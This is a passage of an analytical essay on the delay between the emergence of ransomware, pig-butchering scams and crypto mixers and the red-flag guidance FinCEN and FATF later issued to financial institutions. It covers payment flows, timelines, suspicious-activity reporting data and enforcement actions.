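FinCEN published its first red flags for ransomware payments on 1 October 2020, just over seven years after the first large campaign to collect ransoms in bitcoin began. The delay was more than twice as long as for business email compromise, even though ransomware is much easier to notice because a demand for money appears on the victim's locked screen. Most victims also pay in bitcoin, and anyone can read bitcoin transactions on the blockchain.

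Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer or its files, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment to restore access. Many attackers now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, so a company with good backups may still pay.

### How a ransom reaches the attacker

Suppose that in 2023 criminals lock the files of a company that makes dental equipment. They may have bought access from an initial access vendor, a criminal who finds and sells ways into company networks. The ransom note sends the company to a page on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. The company calls its insurer, which brings in an incident-response firm, and the firm's negotiator settles on $175,000. That was the median payment in 2023, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). The money then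 moves in five steps.

1. The company wires $175,000 from its bank to the incident-response firm. (Some victims skip the firm and go straight to a cryptocurrency exchange.)
2. The firm sends the money to an exchange and buys bitcoin.
3. The firm sends the bitcoin to the address in the attackers' instructions. This usually belongs to an unhosted wallet, meaning that the owner holds the keys himself and no company keeps records on him.
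4. The attackers try to break the trail, for example with a mixer.
5. They sell the coins for ordinary money, often through another exchange.

The company's bank sees a manufacturer paying a cybersecurity firm, which is a normal business expense. The exchange in step 2 sees a customer buy a large amount of bitcoin and send it away at once. The exchange in step 5 can't tell the deposit from any other unless it knows the history of the coins. Only the incident-response firm knows what the payment is for. Because each business sees a different part of the payment, a useful list of red flags has to cover several kinds of business.

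Recalling the money is rarely possible with ransomware, although it worked fairly well for business email compromise. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, and an unhosted wallet has no bank that FinCEN could contact.

### Which attack counts as the first?

The best candidate for the onset is CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment by bitcoin or other methods. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs economic sanctions for the US Treasury, dates its start only to 2013. OFAC's *Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2020) says it infected more than 234,000 computers, about half of them in the United States. Researchers who later traced the ransoms began their count on 5 September 2013. FinCEN's first ransomware reports also date from 2013.

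Ransomware dates back to at least 1989, when a biologist mailed out thousands of floppy disks with a program that hid the names of files on a victim's computer and demanded that the victim mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. The red flags were published almost 31 years after that case. In August 2012 the FBI warned the public about Reveton, which locked the screen, showed a false FBI notice and demanded a "fine" by prepaid card. The red flags came eight years and two months after that warning.

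These earlier starting points are poor for measuring how long banks went without guidance, because most of the red flags FinCEN eventually published concern purchases and transfers of cryptocurrency. They would not have helped a bank notice a cheque to Panama or a prepaid card bought at a corner shop.

There is a better case for a later onset date. CryptoLocker's victims mostly paid a few hundred dollars each, whereas the attackers behind SamSam, which appeared in late 2015, targeted institutions. Over about 34 months they hit the City of Atlanta, the Colorado Department of Transportation and a large healthcare company, among others. Counting from SamSam would make the lag a little under five years, and SamSam is closer than CryptoLocker to the crime banks now see. But the seven-year figure counts from the earliest documented cases, as the figures for the other schemes do, so it is the one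 to compare with them.

### What the Treasury knew before 2020

American officials had dealt with ransomware many times before they gave banks a list. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | Step | Time since September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Justice Department announces action against CryptoLocker and charges against the administrator of the network behind it | 9 months |
| October 2016 | FinCEN's advisory on cyber-events in general | 3 years 1 month |
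| December 2016 | OFAC sanctions CryptoLocker's developer | 3 years 3 months |
| July 2017 | FinCEN's penalty against BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange | 3 years 10 months |
| November 2018 | OFAC publishes two addresses that received SamSam ransoms | 5 years 2 months |
| October 2020 | FinCEN's first ransomware red flags | 7 years 1 month |
| November 2021 | FinCEN's replacement advisory | 8 years 2 months |
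| March 2023 | FATF's report and risk indicators | 9 years 6 months |

The October 2016 advisory explained when banks should report attacks on computer systems and encouraged them to include technical details, such as suspicious internet addresses, in their SARs. A bank that followed it would have reported ransomware attacks that it learned about in some other way. But the advisory covered cyber-events of every kind and did not list signs that a customer was paying a ransom, so it does not count as the first list of red flags.

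The penalty against BTC-e is stronger evidence of a delay. When FinCEN fined the exchange $110 million, it cited ransomware among the crimes whose proceeds BTC-e had handled, and it now lists the case among its actions against ransomware. So FinCEN's staff knew by July 2017 where some attackers sold their bitcoin, more than three years before they published any red flags.

An exchange can automatically check transactions against the two SamSam addresses OFAC published, without using judgement. But an attacker can create a new address in seconds, so a published address identifies past payments to one gang and is of little use against the next. Red flags are less precise than addresses but stay useful for longer.

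### Researchers had already followed the money

Academic researchers also showed before 2020 that ransom payments were traceable. They relied on the fact that one bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses. The payer needs the secret key to each, so addresses used in the same payment probably belong to one owner. A researcher can start with the address in a single ransom note, find the attacker's other addresses this way, and add up what victims sent to all of them. The assumption fails when different people deliberately combine their payments, as the users of some mixers do.

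*Behind Closed Doors* (Liao, Zhao, Doupé and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to CryptoLocker. The researchers collected ransom addresses that victims had posted on forums such as Reddit and expanded them to a group of 968. Between September 2013 and January 2014, those addresses received 795 ransom payments, worth about $310,000 at the time. These figures are minimums, because the researchers could find only addresses linked to the ones they started from.

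Two later studies were broader. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2019) traced 35 ransomware families and found payments of at least $12.8 million from 2013 to mid-2017, most of which went to a few families. For *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018), Huang, Aliapoulios, Li and colleagues ran ransomware to obtain new payment addresses, sent tiny payments to some of them, and watched where the attackers moved the coins. They tracked over $16 million from 19,750 likely victims in two years, followed the money from the victim's purchase of bitcoin to the attacker's sale of it, and found that many attackers had cashed out at BTC-e.

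The last study covered almost the whole route that a red-flag list needs to describe. It appeared more than two years before FinCEN's list, so a lack of data cannot explain the last two years of the delay.

The small payments recorded in the same studies may be a more ordinary reason for the early part of the delay. The CryptoLocker payments averaged about $390, and those in the 2018 study averaged roughly $800. Most early ransoms were well below the $5,000 at which a bank must file a SAR, and below the $2,000 threshold for exchanges, which count as money services businesses. Institutions therefore had no duty to report them even if they recognised them. The traced totals were also small beside the $12 billion in actual and attempted losses that the FBI attributed to business email compromise by 2018. An official who ranked threats by recorded losses would have had little reason to put ransomware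 near the top.

That changed when attackers turned to larger victims. OFAC cited FBI figures showing that reported cases rose 37% from 2018 to 2019 while associated losses rose 147%, which implies that the average loss per case grew about 80%. By 2022 the median payment in FinCEN's data was $124,097.

### The 2020 list and its replacement

FinCEN's *Advisory on Ransomware and the Use of the Financial System* (2020) listed ten red flags that follow the route of a ransom payment fairly closely. Near the start, they include a customer who seems to know little about cryptocurrency but wants to buy a large amount in a hurry, and a company that suddenly buys cryptocurrency with no history of doing so. In the middle, they include an incident-response firm or insurer that receives money from a client and soon afterwards sends an equal amount to an exchange. At the end, they include a customer who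 trades rapidly among several cryptocurrencies with no apparent purpose.

FinCEN also warned incident-response firms and insurers that handling ransoms could make them money transmitters, which have to register with FinCEN and file SARs. This warning may have mattered as much as the red flags, because a firm that negotiated a ransom doesn't need them to recognise the payment.

The Treasury released OFAC's advisory on the same day as FinCEN's, and FinCEN's *Treasury Issues Ransomware Advisories to Increase Awareness and Thwart Attacks* presented both. OFAC's advisory cites FinCEN's as "FIN-2020-A00X", a placeholder for a number that FinCEN had evidently not yet assigned, so the two offices seem to have worked in parallel.

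OFAC's advisory warned that paying a ransom could be illegal, because Americans may not send money to people under sanctions and some ransomware gangs are on the sanctions list. Liability is strict, so a company can face a civil penalty even if it had no way of knowing who was behind the attack. A victim can apply for a licence to pay, but OFAC said it would review applications with a presumption of denial. However, it would treat a prompt and complete report to law enforcement as a significant mitigating factor.

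The combined effect on banks' information is uncertain. One of FinCEN's red flags is a customer telling the bank that a payment is a ransom, and a customer who has read about strict liability might not mention it. But the credit for reporting gave victims a reason to call the FBI. OFAC updated its advisory in September 2021.

FinCEN replaced its first advisory on 8 November 2021, only 13 months after publishing it. It cited recent attacks on critical infrastructure, especially the one on Colonial Pipeline that May. Colonial shut down the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States for several days, which caused petrol shortages in the south-east. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. In June the Justice Department traced the payment along the blockchain and seized 63.7 of those bitcoin, a rare recovery that was possible because investigators had obtained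 the key to the wallet.

The new version had twelve red flags. FinCEN kept the substance of the original ten and added two: a transfer that involves a mixing service, and a customer who communicates with the recipient of a cryptocurrency payment through Tor or an unidentified web portal. FinCEN also discussed cryptocurrencies such as Monero, which conceal the sender and the amount, and told institutions that ransom payments require immediate attention. The revision was modest. Officials already had a list and took about six months after Colonial to update it, compared with seven years to produce the original.

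The addition about Tor seems to have been sensible, since 67% of the reports in FinCEN's later data that named a communication channel named Tor. But a bank would usually learn about an attacker's website from the victim, and monitoring software does not detect it. Monero has been a small part of the problem so far, appearing in 2% of ransomware reports for 2022 to 2024, while bitcoin accounted for 97% of reported transactions.

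FATF's *Countering Ransomware Financing* (2023) came out on 14 March 2023, with its risk indicators in a separate document. The international lag was 29 months, about five months shorter than for business email compromise. FATF drew the indicators from the experience of countries across its network and sorted them by the institution's position in the payment process, so a victim's bank and an exchange can each find the signs it might see. This makes them easier to use than a single list. However, a bank in a country without national guidance had to wait nine and a half years after CryptoLocker to get them.

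### Did reporting improve after the list?

In one study, FinCEN linked 7,395 reports to 4,194 ransomware incidents from 2022 to 2024, with more than $2.1 billion in payments. It had received 3,075 reports in the previous nine years. As of July 2026, the study was still the newest ransomware analysis on FinCEN's list of publications.

Reports could rise simply because there were more attacks, so the table compares them with the closest available count of attacks, the number of ransomware complaints that victims make to IC3. IC3's figures come from its annual reports. FinCEN's 2020 figure comes from an earlier trend report that counted by filing date instead of incident date.

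| Year | Incidents in reports to FinCEN | Complaints to IC3 | FinCEN incidents per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 487 | 2,474 | 20 |
| 2021 | 1,403 | 3,729 | 38 |
| 2022 | 1,206 | 2,385 | 51 |
| 2023 | 1,512 | 2,825 | 54 |
| 2024 | 1,476 | 3,156 | 47 |

Incidents reported to FinCEN nearly tripled between 2020 and 2021, while complaints to IC3 rose by about half. So financial institutions and response firms were reporting a larger share of attacks soon after the first list of red flags, and that share stayed at about half from 2022 onwards. One would expect this pattern if the guidance had worked.

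Other explanations fit nearly as well. The Colonial attack was front-page news, so compliance officers would have known about ransomware after May 2021 even without FinCEN's guidance. OFAC began threatening penalties on the same day FinCEN published the red flags. Ransoms were also growing, so more of them passed the reporting thresholds. The two counts also measure different things, since many people who complain to IC3 never pay, while FinCEN's reports mostly concern payments. The timing suggests the advisories had some effect, but the data cannot separate the effect of the red flags from these other factors.

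It would help to know how many reports carried the key term FinCEN asks for, "CYBER-FIN-2021-A004", because institutions presumably learned it from the advisory. For its study, FinCEN searched for variations of the word "ransomware", so the published figures do not show how many filers used the key term. In 432 of the incidents, the victim was a financial business, which did not need a red flag to recognise an attack on itself.

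The reports also lack detail. Only 42% indicated how the attackers communicated with the victim, 429 did not name the type of ransomware, and 387 gave no specific cryptocurrency address. An address is the most useful detail in a report because investigators can trace the payment from it, as the academic researchers did.

The small fall of 36 incidents in 2024 may not be real, because FinCEN stopped collecting reports on 1 February 2025, when a bank could still have been reviewing a December payment. Payments dropped much further, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million, and FinCEN points to police action against two large groups, ALPHV/BlackCat in December 2023 and LockBit in February 2024.

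FinCEN's dollar totals call for more caution than its counts. For 2013 to 2021, it gives both $2.4 billion from 3,075 reports and $1.56 billion from 3,038. If the reports are otherwise the same, the extra 37 would have to average about $23 million each. The smaller figure is slightly less than the combined amounts FinCEN had earlier reported for 2020 and 2021 alone, $416 million and nearly $1.2 billion. For the later period, the three yearly amounts add up to about $2.45 billion, somewhat more than the headline total.

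Using the larger figure for the early years, about $1.1 billion of reported payments came before October 2020, roughly a quarter of the $4.5 billion reported by the end of 2024. The true share is probably higher, because institutions reported a smaller share of attacks in those years. If they reported 20 incidents per 100 complaints before the list and 50 afterwards, and the unreported payments were similar in size to the reported ones, the share would be about 45%. But many of the unreported early ransoms were small, so the true share is more likely to be between a quarter and 45%.

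## How long did pig-butchering scams run before banks were told what to look for?

FinCEN published its first red flags for pig-butchering scams on 8 September 2023, eight days short of two years after the earliest FBI warning it cites. The delay for business email compromise, also counted from the first public warning, was about nine months longer. The delay for pig butchering grows to about four to eight years if counted from the scams' origin, which accounts usually place in China in the late 2010s.

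FinCEN's study of the period after the alert found that financial institutions had filed 33,904 reports on suspected pig-butchering scams by the end of 2025. The losses that victims reported to the FBI still kept growing.

### From a wrong number to an empty retirement account

The scam often starts with a text message that seems to have reached the wrong person, or a social media message from a supposed old friend. If the victim answers, the scammer spends time winning her trust, then mentions a cryptocurrency investment that has done very well. He sends her to a trading website or app that his organisation controls. Her account there shows large fake profits, and the scammers may let her withdraw a little money to reassure her.

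When her payments slow down, the scammer may show her sudden losses and urge her to make them up. If she asks for her money, he demands "taxes" or a fee for early withdrawal, and once she stops paying he disappears. Most victims realised they had been scammed only when they had to pay a fee to get their money back, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, a news report on FinCEN's study. Some scammers then returned posing as an "asset recovery service" and stole from the same people again.

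The person who writes the messages is often a victim too. Criminal gangs lure people abroad with false job offers and hold them in compounds, mostly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. FATF estimates in its latest report that gangs have forced 120,000 people to carry out online scams in Myanmar alone, according to The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action*. Arresting the person who writes the messages therefore does little harm to the gang.

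The victim usually pays in two steps. TechRadar's *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing file cyber scam* quotes a passage of FinCEN's 2026 alert saying that scammers often tell victims to open an account with a cryptocurrency business. The victim wires money there from her bank, buys cryptocurrency, and sends it to an address that she believes belongs to the investment platform. The theft happens in that last transfer, so the bank handles only a wire to her own account at a genuine company. In business email compromise, the wire at least paired a familiar supplier's name with a strange account number.

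A bank may learn more from how a victim raised the money. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* describes a customer who withdrew nearly $150,000 from a retirement account, opened a line of credit against his home, took out a personal loan and refinanced his mortgage. Lenders had also twice refused him personal loans. He said he was following investment advice from someone he believed was a romantic partner. Any one of these transactions could have been an ordinary financial decision, and the scam was recognised only when somebody saw several of them together.

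Cryptocurrency businesses see a different part of the scam. They often notice customers sending coins to an address linked to scammers, and sometimes find several victims paying into the same one. The money then moves quickly. In a Virginia case that FinCEN cited in its 2023 alert, five victims lost more than $10 million between May and August 2022 through seven websites that imitated a Singapore exchange. The scammers immediately moved the coins through many private wallets and swapping services.

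### Two years, or as many as eight

FinCEN's footnotes give a fairly complete record of what American officials had done before the alert.

| Date | Step | Time before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | FBI warns of a new trend in romance scams | 2 years |
| February 2022 | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission warns of romance scams that involve digital assets | 19 months |
| October 2022 | FBI warns of cryptocurrency investment schemes | 11 months |
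| October 2022 | Justice Department announces the arrest of eleven people for investment fraud, money laundering and related crimes | 11 months |
| November 2022 | Justice Department announces the seizure of the seven web addresses in the Virginia case | 10 months |
| February 2023 | New Jersey orders three website operators to stop, and uses the name "pig butchering" | 7 months |
| March 2023 | FBI warns of a spike in cryptocurrency investment schemes | 6 months |
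| April 2023 | Justice Department seizes over $112 million linked to such schemes | 5 months |

American cases probably began before the FBI's warning in September 2021, since losses for that year came to $907 million. Counting from January 2021, red-flag guidance took two years and eight months to appear. This is close to the lag of almost three years for business email compromise, and much shorter than the seven years for ransomware.

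The scam's start in China is harder to date. FinCEN's alert gives the Chinese name, *sha zhu pan* (loosely, "pig butchering"), but no first case. If the scam began between January 2016 and December 2019, FinCEN's red-flag list came between 3 years 9 months and 7 years 8 months later. That range is too wide to rank the scam's lag against ransomware's. Measuring from the Chinese start is also rather harsh on FinCEN, which gets its reports from American institutions. However, both countries belong to FATF, so a warning could at least have reached the United States through that body before the scam did.

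Much of the 2023 list was already public. Five of its fifteen red flags have footnotes to earlier warnings by the FBI, the Secret Service or New Jersey, and three of them cite the FBI's warning of October 2022. The FBI had also described the small early withdrawal and the false taxes in September 2021. But the FBI wrote its October 2022 warning for the public, and a bank would have had to work out for itself what the scam looks like in a customer's account. FinCEN added signs that a bank could see there, such as a home equity loan that goes straight to a cryptocurrency business. If the October 2022 warning were still counted as the first list, the delay after the first FBI warning would be just under 13 months.

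### What victims lost before and after the alert

The FBI's totals for digital asset investment scams rose from $907 million in 2021 to $7.2 billion in 2025, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. FinCEN's 2023 alert puts the 2022 total at $2.57 billion, and Blockworks' *Investment fraud relating to crypto rose 53% in 2023, FBI says* implies about $3.9 billion for 2023. These totals cover cryptocurrency investment fraud in general, not only pig butchering.

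If losses were spread evenly over 2023, victims had reported losing about $6.2 billion by the time FinCEN published its list. That is between 28% and 33% of all losses to the end of 2025, if the 2024 total was between those of 2023 and 2025. These figures exclude Chinese victims' losses.

The latest total for cryptocurrency investment scam losses is somewhat uncertain. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s $13 Billion Scam Center Alert*, citing the FBI's 2025 figures, reports that investment scams cost over $8.6 billion and that 72% of this involved cryptocurrency. That comes to about $6.2 billion rather than $7.2 billion, but either figure is well above the 2023 level.

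### Did the alert change what banks reported?

On 3 September 2026, FinCEN published a new alert and a study of the reports that about 1,300 institutions filed between 8 September 2023 and 31 December 2025. FinCEN (2026) puts the financial activity in these reports at about $12.7 billion.

| Filer | Reports | Activity reported | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money services businesses, mostly cryptocurrency firms | 18,568 | $5.5 billion | $296,000 |
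| Banks and other depository institutions | 13,810 | $6.4 billion | $463,000 |
| Others | 1,526 | about $0.8 billion | about $520,000 |

FinCEN describes the $12.7 billion as activity "tied to suspected digital asset investment scams", though some press accounts call it money stolen from Americans. The total may well count the same money twice where a bank reported a wire and an exchange reported the coins bought with it. It also includes some payments that banks persuaded customers not to send or recalled in time.

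The number of reports grew by an average of 10.9% a month and the dollar amount by 18%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). Steady growth of 10.9% over the whole period would have made the number of reports in the last month about 16 times the number in the first. The real increase was probably smaller, because averages of monthly changes overstate growth when the numbers fluctuate. If reports rise by half in one month and fall by a third in the next, they return to their starting level, yet the average monthly growth is about 8%.

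Even so, reporting seems to have grown faster than the fraud. The FBI's loss figures rose by a little over 80% between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.5% a month. The difference suggests that institutions became better at recognising the scam, as red-flag lists are meant to help them do.

It could also mean that they became better at labelling it, because the alert had given them a key term. An analyst who had never read the alert might have described the same wire differently, and FinCEN could have missed her report. The study can't show whether this happened, because it begins on the day of the alert and has no earlier months for comparison. FinCEN's ransomware data are better in this respect because they go back to 2013.

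FinCEN's June 2022 advisory on elderly victims would not have been enough warning. It focused on people over 60, who accounted for only about a quarter of the scam reports, so a bank that watched mainly its older customers would have missed most of the victims.

### Why more reports did not mean lower losses

A suspicious activity report alerts the authorities to a payment but does not stop it. Suppose a victim sends $5,000 in March, $20,000 in April and $125,000 in June, and discovers the fraud in July when the scammer asks for a tax payment. If an analyst at her bank concludes in late April that the second transfer is suspicious, the bank has 30 days to file a report and may not tell her that it has done so. Even if the report reaches FinCEN on time, she can still send the $125,000 unless someone at the bank persuades her not to or refuses the payment.

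FinCEN found that banks often discovered the scams only after major losses, and that an institution typically saw just one phase of the scam. The money had usually moved on by then. Minfin's *Криптовалюти, дипфейки та сотні кол-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of FATF's latest report, reports that stolen money can leave the financial system in three to five minutes, or two in some cases, while victims take about 20 hours on average to realise they have been defrauded. That average must include much quicker frauds, since a pig-butchering victim may go on trusting the platform until it refuses to pay her.

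FATF considers the first 24 to 72 hours critical for freezing funds (Muncaster, 2026, *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*). Business email compromise is sometimes discovered within that time, when the supposed sender of the payment order hears about it. In the invented case above, only a payment made in the last days before the victim realized it was a scam would fall within that period.

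The victim may also resist help. Banks told FinCEN about customers who insisted they were following trusted advisers but were reluctant to give details. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch told Muncaster that scammers often groom customers to trust them over their bank. BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, but the banks' own reports support his claim. Even when a red flag prompts a bank employee to ask the right question, the customer may give an answer the scammer prepared.

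These obstacles explain why reporting alone would not bring losses down, but the alert may still have helped, since losses might have risen further without it. Publicity may also have encouraged more victims to complain to the FBI, which would make the growth in losses look larger than it was. Blockworks noted that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, disputed the FBI's picture, arguing that worldwide losses to crypto investment scams had been falling in the years before 2024. As with business email compromise, nobody has published a count of the payments that the red flags stopped, so their effect on losses can only be guessed.

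### The second alert turns to the launderers

The 2023 list was mostly about victims. Only one or two of its fifteen flags could help an institution notice the scammers' own accounts. One example is a customer who receives a large amount of ether, converts it to a coin with lower fees and abruptly sends it away. Yet officials already knew something about the laundering, because the Justice Department had announced the Virginia case ten months before the alert. FinCEN made the same choice with business email compromise. Its first list for that crime had only one flag for the bank that receives the stolen money.

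The alert of September 2026 has sixteen red flags in three groups. One group still concerns victims but covers newer versions of the fraud. A customer may say that a government agency told her to pay in cryptocurrency, or she may empty a retirement account to buy gold for a courier to collect. Another flag is a customer who has hired a "law firm" to recover stolen money and cannot produce proper documents. Some scammers now pose as FinCEN, and FinCEN tells institutions to be wary of any money services business that claims its approval.

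The other two groups concern laundering techniques and guarantee marketplaces, which are online markets where scam operators buy laundering and other criminal services. The flags include transactions with addresses that blockchain analysis has linked to such a market, and customers who use a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency that holds a fixed value, usually one dollar) whose issuer advertises that nobody can freeze it. Cryptocurrency exchanges can use these flags, but many are of little use to a bank without blockchain-tracing software. For such a bank, the 2023 list is probably still more practical.

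FinCEN also asked for more detailed reports, with chat logs, phone numbers, blockchain addresses and the web addresses of fake platforms, and introduced a new key term, "FIN-2026-SCAMCENTERS". The second alert came three years after the first, whereas FinCEN replaced its first ransomware advisory after 13 months, following the Colonial Pipeline attack. Pig butchering cost far more than ransomware, but its losses were spread across tens of thousands of households, and no single event like Colonial Pipeline forced a revision.

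### When did FATF publish a list?

On 9 November 2023, two months after FinCEN's first alert, FATF, the Egmont Group and Interpol published a joint report, *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-enabled Fraud*, which included risk indicators (CMS, *FATF/Interpol/Egmont Group*, 2023). They must have begun work on it well before the alert came out, so the short interval is not evidence of a quick response.

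The report covered online fraud in general, so the international lag depends on whether its list of red flags counts as guidance on pig butchering. If it does, the lag is two months, compared with about 34 for business email compromise and 29 for ransomware. A stricter count requires a document specifically about pig butchering, which FATF took much longer to produce.

FATF published its next paper on fraud, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement of the paper (FATF 2026), it said that 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those it had assessed, had identified fraud as a major money-laundering risk. The paper briefly discusses scam centres and explains how FATF's existing standards apply to fraud, but it has no red flags. In July, Boffa reported FATF's finding that regulators, banks and cryptocurrency companies still faced "significant and ongoing challenges" in detecting and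 stopping money from scam compounds.

The first specific list came from a regional body, APG, whose *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking Report* (2026), also from July, has an appendix of red-flag indicators. The report came 34 months after FinCEN's alert and covers the region where most of the compounds are. FATF's own report, *Combating End-to-End Illicit Financial Flows Linked to Scam Compounds*, followed on 5 November 2026, so on the strict count the international lag is at least 38 months, the longest of the three schemes.

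FATF found that countries are better at following the money after a victim has paid than at disrupting the scam beforehand. It wants them to also look for earlier signs, including fraudulent advertisements, recruitment activity, malicious web addresses and suspicious phone numbers. Those signs appear mainly in the records of social media and telephone companies, so a bank cannot write a monitoring rule for them unless those companies share their data.

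## How did regulators respond to cryptocurrency mixers?

FinCEN published its first red flag for cryptocurrency mixers on 9 May 2019, about eight years after Bitcoin Fog, one of the earliest mixers, began operating. The delay was similar for ransomware, but the government's later policy on mixers was much less settled. Over the next four years it fined the operator of one mixer, sanctioned others and proposed a reporting rule for mixing in general. By October 2026 it had lifted the most disputed of the sanctions and withdrawn the proposed rule.

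Mixers exist because blockchains are public. Anyone who knows who owns an address can see every payment into and out of it. A mixer makes it hard for an outsider to match one person's deposits with her withdrawals.

### Two ways to hide a payment

In a custodial mixer, the operator holds the customers' coins. Suppose Maria sends 2 bitcoin to a mixer that charges 2.5%, and 19 other customers send it a total of 58 bitcoin on the same day. The next day the operator pays her 1.95 bitcoin at a new address, in instalments of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, using coins from other customers. The blockchain shows her deposit and dozens of payments of various sizes, but not which three are hers. The operator has to know this to pay the right people, so police who seize his records may be able to match everybody's deposits and withdrawals. Maria also has to trust him not to steal her coins.

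A smart-contract mixer has no such operator, because a smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when somebody sends it a transaction. The best-known mixer of this type is Tornado Cash, which launched on Ethereum in 2019.

1. Maria's software creates a secret number. She sends exactly 10 ether (Ethereum's currency) to the contract, along with a scrambled version of the number, which the contract adds to a list.
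2. Forty-nine other deposits of 10 ether arrive, each with its own scrambled number. Because all the deposits are equal, the amounts reveal nothing.
3. Some weeks later, Maria asks the contract to pay 10 ether to a new address. She attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the fifty entries, which doesn't reveal which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays. It also records a one-time code derived from her secret, so she can't withdraw twice.

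An observer knows only that the withdrawal came from one of fifty deposits, with a 2% chance for each. The protection is weaker if users are careless. If a thief made 40 of the 50 deposits and later withdraws all 400 ether to one address, the match is obvious. If he uses forty new addresses instead, an exchange that receives any of the fifty withdrawals must assume an 80% chance that the coins are stolen, even when they are Maria's.

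Mixing itself is fairly easy to detect. The addresses of the Tornado Cash contracts are public, so an exchange with tracing software can spot coins that came from them. Custodial mixers are harder to trace because they can keep changing addresses. Unlike the wires in business email compromise, which looked ordinary but were clearly criminal once somebody noticed them, a deposit from a mixer looks unusual at once. However, the exchange can't tell from the blockchain whether the customer is hiding a crime or just keeping her savings private.

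### Eight years to the first red flag

Bitcoin Fog is the best candidate for the start of money laundering through mixers. Roman Sterlingov ran it for roughly ten years before his arrest in April 2021, according to the Justice Department's account in Blockworks, so it must have started in about 2011. Blockworks reports that it handled 1.3 million bitcoin, worth around $400 million at the time. L33tz and Baydakova, who covered his appeal, give a government figure of close to $336 million, of which $78 million, less than a quarter, was related to darknet markets (hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods). A court sentenced Sterlingov to 12.5 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

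Larry Harmon, an Ohio man, ran Helix, another custodial mixer, from 2014 to 2017. It moved about 350,000 bitcoin, worth around $300 million at the time, and many of its customers came from darknet markets. Helix closed before FinCEN had published any red flags for mixers. The publication lag, counted from Helix's opening, is about five years.

FinCEN issued two documents that addressed mixers on the same day in May 2019. One was a general advisory on the criminal use of virtual currency. Its long list of red flags included the use of a mixing service, since the customer may be hiding transfers between known wallets and darknet markets. The other was guidance on which cryptocurrency businesses count as money transmitters. It included anyone who accepts coins and sends them on in a way that hides their source, but not someone who only supplies software that others use to do this. Helix and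 Bitcoin Fog were clearly money transmitters under this guidance. Whether the developers of Tornado Cash had only supplied software became a matter for the courts.

The one red flag in the general advisory counts here as a list, though arguably a thin one, because it names mixing and gives institutions a sign to look for. It helped only businesses that could trace coins. FinCEN does not appear to have published a list devoted to mixers since, although its 2021 ransomware advisory included a red flag for them. If only a dedicated list counts, the publication lag has not ended.

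FATF had defined mixers and named several much earlier, in its June 2014 report on virtual currencies, but that report gave no red flags. It then spent five years deciding which businesses its standards should cover. Its June 2015 guidance concentrated on exchanges between virtual and ordinary currency. In October 2018 it amended its Recommendation 15 to cover virtual assets and the businesses that handle them. In June 2019 it set out what countries had to require of those businesses, including a licence or registration and, for transfers above $1,000, the names of the sender and recipient.

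FATF published its first red flags for virtual assets on 14 September 2020, drawing on more than a hundred case studies from member countries. One category covered signs of anonymity, including mixing. The international lag was 16 months, about half as long as for business email compromise or ransomware, but FATF had described mixers more than six years before publishing the red flags.

It made some sense for FATF to write the standards first. Exchanges are the businesses best placed to notice coins from a mixer, and in many countries they had no duty to report suspicious transactions until governments applied the new standards. Few businesses there would have read FATF red flags in 2014. But FinCEN had told American exchanges in March 2013 that they were money transmitters, so the lack of a legal duty can't explain why FinCEN took another six years to publish red flags.

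### Sanctions and a proposed rule

Enforcement followed its own timetable, and most of it came well after the red flag.

| Date | Step | Time since FinCEN's first red flag |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Federal agents arrest Helix's operator | 9 months |
| October 2020 | FinCEN fines him $60 million | 17 months |
| May 2022 | OFAC sanctions Blender.io | 3 years |
| August 2022 | OFAC sanctions Tornado Cash | 3 years 3 months |
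| October 2023 | FinCEN proposes a rule on mixing | 4 years 5 months |
| November 2024 | Appeals court rules against the Tornado Cash sanctions | 5 years 6 months |
| March 2025 | OFAC removes Tornado Cash from its list | 5 years 10 months |
| August 2025 | Jury convicts a Tornado Cash developer on one of three charges | 6 years 3 months |
| October 2026 | FinCEN withdraws the proposed rule | 7 years 5 months |

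FinCEN's first fine against a mixer covered two unregistered businesses that Harmon ran. Helix had closed before the red flag existed, and he ran Coin Ninja from 2017 to 2020. Harmon had failed to register, to run an anti-money-laundering programme and to report suspicious transactions. Older rules already required all three, so FinCEN did not need a red flag to fine him, and other institutions learned little from the fine about how to recognise a mixer's customers.

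Sanctions affect exchanges more directly, because exchanges must block any property of the sanctioned party. OFAC first sanctioned a mixer when it listed Blender.io, a custodial service. OFAC said North Korean hackers had used it to process $20.5 million of the roughly $620 million they stole from a blockchain linked to the game Axie Infinity. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash three months after Blender.io.

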